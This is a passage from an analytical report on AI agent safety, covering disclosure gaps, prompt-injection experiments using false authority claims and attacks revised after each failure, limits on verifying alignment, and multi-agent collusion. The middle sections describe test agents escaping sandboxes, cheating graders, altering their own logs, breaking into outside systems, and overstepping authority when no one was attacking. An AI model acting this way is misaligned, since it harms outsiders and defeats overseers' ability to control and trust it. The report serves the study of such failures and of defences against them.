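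Eight of these items cover safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56 per cent). That share was 66 per cent for the business platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat applications. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the Index documents testing by outsiders for only three. Results on capability benchmarks were available for nine agents.

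Only four agents had their own system card (a published report on a system's abilities, risks and tests): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the Index's case studies lists only two, so the count apparently depends on what qualifies as a system card. A card for the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

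Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the agents, so a blank entry shows only that they found nothing. The developer may have kept a test secret, published it somewhere obscure or never run it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The findings are also nine months old, and products in this market change quickly. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure is improving.

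### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to make agents in use more visible. An agent identifier would show a website or a person that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would check an agent's activity as it happens and flag or block problems, such as a breach of its permissions. Activity logs would preserve selected inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace an incident to its source. The Index gives a rough idea of how far developers had gone in making agents visible by the end of 2025.

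| Proposal | Practice among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Seven publish stable technical details by which websites can recognise them. Six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, there is no documented default of disclosing that they are AI. |
| Real-time monitoring | Five let users watch critical actions live. Twelve offer users no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when they reach a limit. |
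| Activity logs | Ten show a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning. Six show summarised reasoning without the detailed record. |

Only the first row fairly measures adoption. A developer may monitor its agents internally without saying so, and a record shown on a user's screen may not be kept for investigators.

ChatGPT Agent has the strongest identifier. It attaches a digital signature to every request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against OpenAI's published key. This proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the user authorised a particular purchase. The technique uses an existing internet standard, yet no other agent in the Index had adopted it. One likely reason is that websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself,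 while Perplexity maintains that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant. As long as anonymous agents get into websites more easily, a developer that identifies its agent puts its customers at a disadvantage.

All three proposals have drawbacks. An expense agent's log contains receipts, hotel addresses and perhaps the emails it searched, so a complete record would be valuable to a thief or a prying employer. An identifier linked to a named person would let websites track her agent across the internet. Chan and colleagues recognised the threat to privacy and the danger of giving more power to the large companies that would hold the data. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer could avoid these measures entirely unless the providers of tools or computing resources required them, which would give those providers more power too.

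Better design can reduce the loss of privacy. An identifier can name the product without naming the user. The deployer can keep the log, delete routine entries after a set time and release the rest only after an incident. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations require access to incident-related records and independent review when they deploy an agent. Deployers still have to decide how long to keep data, because deleting it early protects privacy but can destroy evidence of harms that come to light months later.

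Companies can reasonably withhold some material as trade secrets, because competitors could copy an agent's instructions or use its written reasoning to train their own models. But trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing to show the material to an auditor in confidence. It hardly applies to the facts that are most often missing, such as whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent and what they found. A developer may also need to fix a weakness before publishing it, which justifies a delay of a few weeks.

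### Inability and unwillingness

One practical way to tell a technical problem from a choice is to check whether any developer has already solved it. Claude Code had public information on all eight safety items in the Index, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it on only one each. All three are chat applications, so a lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain the gap. Developers choose whether to publish test results, document how to stop an agent and let websites recognise it. These steps may be expensive, and a small company may never have run the tests, but selling an untested agent is also a choice.

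Other gaps arise because several companies share the work of building an agent. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model, so neither has all the information a regulator might want. HubSpot could still test typical set-ups and publish the results. It has disclosed that an outside firm tested Breeze's security, but not the methods or findings.

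Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model's written reasoning is faithful, or how to condense thousands of words of activity into a warning that a busy user will notice and understand. Requiring more disclosure would not solve these technical problems, and it could make the second one worse by giving users more to read. Disclosure could help the public, though, because much of the information it lacks would fit in a few pages that a developer could write now. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

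## Do technical safeguards hold in real use?

Even if a developer publishes every test result, those results show only how its safeguards performed in tests. In real use, strangers write much of what an agent reads, and the companies that run it change its settings. There are now three kinds of evidence on whether safeguards hold under these conditions: experiments with prompt injection, mathematical results about what anyone can prove, and a series of incidents in 2026.

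### Why an agent cannot ignore what it reads

Prompt injection would be easy to stop if all instructions came from the user and everything else was data. Conventional software can enforce such a boundary. A well-written database program, for example, treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, never as a command. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of an incoming email as one stream. Labels mark where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the email only as data.

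Even a perfect boundary would not solve the problem, because a useful agent has to act on some of what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement is a claim rather than an instruction, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true. A defence that stopped the agent from relying on anything in the email would also block refunds that the department head had approved. Agents also read material meant to instruct them, such as files that explain how to do a certain kind of task.

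Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether existing defences can detect false claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of emails to an office assistant that can send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two detectors made by Meta then scored every email for signs of injection. A score of 1 would mean that a detector always rated the version with the false claim as more suspicious, and guessing would score 0.5. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test partly guarantees this result, since nobody could tell from the email alone what the user had authorised, but it still shows a real weakness because these detectors examine only the email.

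Training a model to resist injection did not help either. SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model that researchers trained for this purpose. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply to 88 per cent of the emails that asserted authority, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary Llama. The rates for the neutral emails were almost as high, at 85 and 50 per cent, so both models often went beyond the user's request whether or not the email asserted authority. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55 per cent of them, while ordinary Llama warned about 90 per cent.

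### How often attacks succeed

An attacker who can revise a failed message is far more dangerous than one who sends everyone the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another copy, which was acting as an office assistant without permission to send replies. The attacking copy had the assistant's instructions and received feedback after each failure. It could make three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. Its successful emails generally contained a false claim of permission that appeared to come from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then sent the best emails, unchanged, to three other models.

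| Model under attack | Emails used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary test emails, not adapted to the model | 0.67 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Emails revised after each failure | 96.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | Best emails against Claude, reused unchanged | 63.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | Best emails against Claude, reused unchanged | 89.3 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Best emails against Claude, reused unchanged | 92.6 per cent |

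A developer who had run only the ordinary test emails would have concluded that the assistant was almost immune. The 96.7 per cent figure comes from conditions that favour the attacker, since few real attackers know an assistant's instructions or can see why an attempt failed. But an attacker can practise on her own agent first, and the last three rows of the table suggest that what she learns will often work on someone else's. The study covers only one action, sending an email, by models whose developers have since released newer ones. It did not measure how often attackers try this or how much harm they do.

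Agents also exceeded their authority when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user said beforehand that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. However, users have to think of giving this instruction before they know what the agent will read.

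Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. The department head may have approved the refund, or an attacker may only have written that she has. If the two situations look identical to the agent, it must pay with the same probability, *a*, in both. It then wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *a* and wrongly pays the attacker with probability *a*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 5 per cent of the time stops 95 per cent of these attacks but also refuses 95 per cent of honest requests.

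The proof assumes that the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. It can if it is able to look up the approval in the company's own records or ask the department head, although each question adds to the load on people who already answer too many. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem does not establish whether indistinguishable cases will always exist, but they expect attackers to keep finding claims that an agent cannot check. That seems likely for an agent that deals with the public, and much less likely for one that handles refunds using a single approvals database.

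### What the impossibility results rule out

The second of Großmann's three claims is that nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet its target. This claim rests partly on results from theoretical computer science.

Some of these results show that a question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. For example, a checker that could tell whether any given agent would ever email customer data to a stranger could also tell whether any given program ever finishes. We could build an agent that runs the program and, if it finishes, emails the data, and then run the checker on that agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker cannot exist. Großmann cites a similar result for monitors, which shows that for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide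 during a run whether an action will cause harm.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every case, but there can be far too many to check in practice. A system with only 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking even simple properties of common neural networks belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

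Großmann draws on a 2026 paper by Agarwal, *No Certificate for Alignment*, that applies both kinds of result directly to alignment. Agarwal studies the problem of determining whether a system satisfies a given alignment property on every possible input. He shows that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, for feed-forward networks, which pass information through only once. It is undecidable for designs that can run any program. He also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited, since an agent might behave well on the first million inputs and badly on the next.

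According to the main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably, all simultaneously. Engineers can often do without one of these properties. For example, a checker that approves only agents without a payment tool is incomplete, because it rejects many agents that would never misuse one. But it is quick, and it never approves an agent that could spend money through such a tool.

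*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that tolerating a small error rate does not avoid the impossibility results, and calls its overall case "airtight", which is too strong. A worst-case result shows that some systems defeat every checker, but engineers may still be able to check their particular system. Großmann himself says that his sources do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He rightly defends worst-case reasoning for anyone who wants a general guarantee, but most deployers need something narrower. A bank that wants to stop its agent from transferring more than 500 dollars can enforce that limit in the payment software without proving anything about the model.

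Narrow guarantees hold only where their assumptions do. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested a guarantee about how sensitive a system's numerical representation of a text is to small edits. The guarantee was valid whenever its mathematical condition was met, but that was true for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30 per cent of short queries designed to cause trouble.

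Guarantees that hold separately may also fail when combined, as *CAGE* (2026) proves for agents that rely on uncertain information from their tools. Suppose an expense agent may approve meals up to 100 dollars, and a tool reports a 75-dollar meal. The true amount could be up to 10 dollars higher, and the claim could belong to a category with an 80-dollar limit. A check for the first error passes because 85 dollars is within the 100-dollar limit, and a separate check for the second passes because 75 dollars is within the 80-dollar limit. But if both errors occur, the agent could approve an 85-dollar claim against an 80-dollar limit.

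### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which OpenAI had set up to work separately and without internet access, exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, left one another messages there and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in it.

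Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had a task that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did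 not check how the agents found their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

Later reports cast serious doubt on Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then gave its goal as a reason to continue. METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was out of scope. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR's figures are somewhat uncertain because it relied on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

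Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of test, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. Staff took the damaged service offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents had found a new way out.

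### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open through a misunderstanding.

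The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 first noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

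The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran 122 tests with seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of these actions involved breaking out of their sandbox.

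All three organisations had switched off some safeguards in order to measure what the models could do at their most capable.

| Organisation | Safeguards switched off | Internet access | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filters against dangerous cyber requests, the instructions used in its products, and automated review of risky actions | Blocked, until agents found a way around the controls | Sandbox, network controls and general security monitoring |
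| Anthropic | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Left open by mistake | The models' safety training |
| AISI | The developers' cyber filters | Open on purpose | Sandbox, general security monitoring and the models' alignment training |

These incidents provide little evidence about safeguards that were not running. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that the protections in their released products would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI tested this afterwards and found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined, and that its product's instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards with the benefit of hindsight.

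The incidents are better evidence about the safeguards that were still in place. OpenAI's sandbox and network controls failed against agents that kept looking for flaws. Safety training did not stop two of Anthropic's models after signs appeared that their targets were real. General monitoring at OpenAI and AISI raised the decisive alerts only after agents had acted against outsiders. Developers also have reason to run their newest models with the fewest safeguards, because they must measure a model's abilities before they can decide which safeguards it needs. Protections designed for customers may therefore be absent when the developer knows least about the model.

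### Misaligned agents or careless organisations?

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. On this reading, organisations gave capable agents badly designed tasks, left routes to the outside world open and monitored the agents too little. This would explain why so much of the trouble involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be, and why agents that had been looking for a fictional company attacked a real one. It would also explain how the harm reached outsiders, since an agent in a properly sealed environment cannot harm anyone outside it, whatever its aims. AISI adds that it never told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

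Some agents continued after writing that they were exceeding their task, which carelessness cannot explain. It also does not explain why models differed in the same tests. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Differences in ability may explain part of this gap, because a weaker model may fail to devise or carry out a plan for such action. But in some runs an agent took unsanctioned action even though AISI had given it what it needed to finish the task properly.

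The other reading, that the agents were misaligned, fits these facts better. OpenAI attributes the conduct partly to training. Agents were sometimes rewarded for cheating or probing their surroundings, and this behaviour became more common as training continued. The attack on Hugging Face also counts as misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because agents joined it knowing that it was out of scope. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suits an agent that fulfils a request in a way the requester would not have accepted.

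Anthropic's cases are more mixed. When a developer has told a model that everything is simulated, it is partly excusable for the model to treat a real server as simulated. The excuse is weaker for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic's later admission that its audits had missed severe misalignment also fits poorly with its first account. The company has an interest in concluding that the test was at fault rather than the model, because a test is easier to fix.

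Both readings are needed to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had acted on the alert in June, the same agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July. The missed alert would also have mattered much less if the agents had stopped when they recognised that they were out of scope. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports both readings too. The company changed the software around the model but not the model itself, so the disposition remained, but better configuration mostly kept the model from acting on it.

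A company that blames only its test set-up will close the open connection, but its agents may find another route, as they did at OpenAI within days of the repair, while one that blames only the model will retrain it and may leave the connection open. The evidence also makes it less likely that safety can be built into an agent and then left alone, because in each case people decided which protections to run and how closely to watch the agents.

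### One failure in 100,000

Misconduct occurred in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's records, or about four in 100,000. These were unusual tests, so the figure does not measure how often Claude misbehaves for customers. Even a rate that low can produce many failures when agents do enough work.

Suppose that agents take 50 million actions a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong. Although the agents are 99.999 per cent reliable, they would fail 500 times a day. A monitor that stopped 89 per cent of these failures, the share of planted dangerous commands that Claude Code's auto mode blocked, would still miss 55 a day.

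A rate that low is also hard to confirm. By the rule used earlier for plane tickets, a developer would need about 300,000 actions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100,000 goes wrong. Agents working at this scale would take that many actions in under nine minutes, but somebody would have to check all of them.

A rate measured on ordinary work also does not apply when someone attacks the agent. In the email experiment, revising the messages raised the attack's success rate from under 1 per cent to almost 97 per cent against the same model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for this reason that the 0.1 per cent of cases a system fails are more informative than its 99.9 per cent score. An attacker who learns what those cases have in common can produce more of them, and the 500 failures might then all occur at the same bank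 on the same morning.

Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many uses do not require perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures can accumulate and spread from one system to others. How much this matters depends on the harm each failure does. If each of the 500 failures puts a receipt in the wrong category and costs two dollars to correct, the total is 1,000 dollars a day, or a five-hundredth of a cent per agent action, which would not justify delaying a useful product. But 500 disclosures of patients' medical records a day would be intolerable, because no correction could make the information private again.

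Approximate safety is enough when each failure does little harm and someone notices it in time to reverse it. A misfiled receipt is easy to correct if the accounts department finds it at the end of the month, but the same error can become hard to fix if every later report builds on it. Failures must also be largely independent, so that a single cause does not produce thousands at once. Sorting receipts and drafting replies for a person to send can meet these conditions, but deleting the only copy of a file cannot. For such actions, a deployer needs a limit that holds even when the model is wrong, such as a backup that the agent has no permission to change.

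## Are agents that behave well alone safe together?

A backup that no agent has permission to change protects a file however many agents work on it. But a spending limit of 500 dollars a day for each agent still lets a team of ten spend 5,000. Großmann's third claim is that alignment is like the spending limit, so developers have to establish it again for groups of agents and for the institutions they deal with. The spending limit shows that a safeguard that works for one agent can fail for a group, but how often this happens and whether better agents would prevent it are empirical questions.

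### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) takes its distinction between three kinds of group failure from the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to fit their work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had teams of Claude agents build a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent. In one team, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code, which gave 70 per cent of the weight to an article's misinformation score and ranked the articles with the highest total scores first. Neither saw the other's work, and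 88 per cent of the recommended articles were misinformation. A single agent given the same task also missed the target, but only 20 per cent of its recommended articles were misinformation.

In a conflict, agents pursue incompatible goals and harm one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents harmed other agents or destroyed resources to get materials faster. Agents that serve different people can come into conflict for more ordinary reasons. For example, two travel-booking agents that want the same hotel room might each loyally serve their own user by making and cancelling provisional bookings to keep the other out.

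Collusion means that agents cooperate at someone else's expense. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products, and each firm had lower costs for a different product. The agents could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they soon divided the market, with each selling mainly the product for which its firm had lower costs.

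It is less clear whether this hurt buyers. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50. If both firms had competed, the lower-cost firm would have sold about 47 units and the other about 27, at a price of about 63. The agents often settled near 80 and 5 units, which gives a price of 57.50, so buyers would have paid less. But if its rival had left altogether, the lower-cost firm would have earned the most by selling 60 units at 70, which is above the competitive price. A divided market is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself prove that buyers have lost money.

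### One agent against a team

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, compared the same model working alone and in a team whose members had different roles. They chose 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal, and each scenario drew on a case brought by a US federal agency. The other two were programming tasks: the news recommender and a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

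Seven AI models scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from Claude's published constitution. The researchers scored the programs without a judge by running them and measuring the results. The business measure was views or cost per patient, and the ethical measure was the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

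In one scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and mentioned that its most profitable customers often came from poorer households and certain minorities. A single agent refused to target these groups and proposed fairer loans, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed focusing on postal areas with household incomes below 45,000 dollars and planned how to document the policy in case regulators objected. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

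The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores. This explains only part of the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1, which was 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale and 2.27 points without the refusals. The difference also appeared with human judges. Crowdworkers who did not know which system had written a proposal gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, although only one person rated each of the 74 proposals.

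The transcripts suggest why teams did worse. When a single agent refuses, the work stops, but when one member of a team objected, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Reviewers helped little. One agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 members each.

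These results do not show that teams are generally less ethical. Shen and colleagues picked tasks that reward misconduct, and found no consistent gap between single agents and teams for two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so there was little room for a team to score lower. With the newer Claude model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two settings, which suggests that good behaviour can sometimes carry over to a group. In the news task, however, single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap stayed as wide as before. A deployer could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur without testing the team.

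### Does the group create the fault or expose it?

Communication can change a group's behaviour even when its members share a goal. Großmann describes a 2026 study in which Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common objective and a private channel. Nobody told the agents to collude, but private communication could lead some to pursue conflicting goals and lower the group's performance. Talk of collusion did not always lead to collusive acts, so a monitor that read only the messages would raise some false alarms. Großmann also cites a study in which Bajaj and colleagues kept the models and prompts the same but changed the order in which agents interacted, which could substantially alter the group's decision. Tests run in one order are therefore weaker evidence about how the agents will behave in another.

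Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In the consultancy experiment, single agents averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when they did what the client asked. The teams may have exposed weaknesses that each agent already had, and the improvement with Opus 4.5 fits that explanation in two of the three settings. Whether the weaknesses already existed matters less to a deployer, because testing each agent alone would have missed the problem either way.

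Perfect alignment might not be enough either, depending on what the agents are aligned to. Agents that are perfectly loyal to their own users can still fight or collude, because the users' interests differ from one another's and from everyone else's. Agents that gave fair weight to everyone affected would have much less reason to fight or collude. They could still miscoordinate, because a well-intentioned agent that writes documentation may not know what another agent has put in the code.

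### When permissible requests overwhelm an office

Agents can also cause harm together without interacting. Many public offices rely on comments, applications and legal filings taking people time to write. Großmann argues that agents can make these so easy to produce that they overwhelm institutions built to handle the number people can write themselves.

Suppose an office can review 100 applications a day and normally receives 90. If agents make applying so easy that 270 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 170 a day. After 20 working days, 3,400 applications are waiting, and a new applicant must wait 34 working days. Every application may be honest, and every agent may have done what its user wanted. No test of a single agent would find a fault, because the harm depends on how many people use agents.

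Großmann argues for this but gives no figures on how often it happens. Offices can also adapt. A fee would discourage careless applications but also poor applicants. A limit per person is fairer but requires the office to know whom each agent represents. An office that uses its own agents to sort the applications has to supervise them. Großmann wants developers and institutions to coordinate directly when such a surge begins, which would be quicker than waiting for each office to redesign its procedures.

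### Separate markets for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose controls for whole networks of agents. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. Such a network might have no single developer to test it and no clear moment when it became generally intelligent. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks beyond any single member's abilities.

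Their plan has four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. An important part of market design is insulating the agents. They would work in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and would get outside data through approved channels. People would verify payments, messages and other outputs before they took effect in the real world.

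Insulation would contain a collective failure that nobody had predicted, but the human check is a weak point. If 1,000 agents each made ten payments a day and each review took one minute, the reviews would occupy about 21 full-time staff, who would be as prone to approval fatigue as anyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) allows for boundaries of different strength. High-risk sectors might require agents to pass tests in a sealed market first, while low-risk sectors might not. Shopping agents need a fairly open boundary to be useful, so insulation would be weakest in the sectors where agents have the most contact with the public.

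### A governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues respond to the DeepMind proposal with a way to police agents in such a market. Their governance graph is a public diagram of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the version they tested, a firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. Good conduct moves it back towards active.

A public file called the manifest sets out the rules. Each rule states whom it covers, what they must do, under what conditions, and what happens if they do not. A ban in an agent's instructions usually doesn't specify a consequence. A detection program called the Oracle checks public data, such as the quantities each firm sells, against the rules. If it finds evidence of a violation, a second program, the Controller, imposes the manifest's penalty and records it in a log that nobody can edit. Neither program needs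 access to an agent's reasoning.

The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If *G* is the extra profit from colluding, *p* the chance that monitoring leads to a penalty, and *S* the size of the penalty, a firm has no financial reason to collude when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

If collusion brings in an extra 300 dollars and monitoring catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 600 dollars.

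Pierucci and colleagues argue that the graph is also easier to check than the agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that might misbehave together, but designers have to verify the graph only once, however many agents join. This is too optimistic because *p* and *G* both depend on what the agents can do. A more capable agent may find a form of collusion that is more profitable or harder to detect, and the designers would then have to check the graph again.

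Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in the two-firm market described above. They paired three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in six combinations and ran each condition 90 times. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how much more divided the market was than under ordinary competition.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
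|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0 per cent |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.02 | 44.4 per cent |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6 per cent |

The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. This is good evidence that telling agents not to collude is a poor substitute for enforcement. But the threat of penalties was not enough by itself, since the Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

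The experiment leaves some doubt about what the agents learned. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to grade the result, so a pair that found another way to collude would have appeared to stop colluding. Agents under the graph also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it, and this feedback may have contributed to the result along with the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms and no direct communication is much simpler than a real one.

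The fines worked even though Kolt doubts that financial penalties can motivate software. These agents had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine counted against their goal. A fine might not deter an agent with a different goal, such as passing a test by any means, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Suspension works whatever the agent's goal is, provided the agent cannot get around it.

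### Technical fix or governance?

The governance graph is a technical safeguard in that it is software and can warn or suspend an agent without waiting for a court. But it also contains rules, penalties and a way back to good standing, as systems of governance usually do. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as a move from software engineering to mechanism design, the study of rules that make good conduct the best choice for self-interested parties.

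The design therefore supports both the technical view that engineers can build protections that act as fast as an agent does and the governance view that some protections have to lie outside the agent. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that developers need only make each agent safe.

Code also cannot determine which kinds of coordination to forbid. A program that measures only specialisation would treat two firms that divide a market, and may be colluding, the same as two ambulance services that divide a city and are probably saving lives. Someone has to make that judgement, hear appeals and decide whether an agent's owner or developer pays its fine. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the rules and ran the market, and the firms could not leave. Real companies could move their agents to a market without such rules unless a law or contract required them to stay.

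## Can laws, standards and audits make agents safer?

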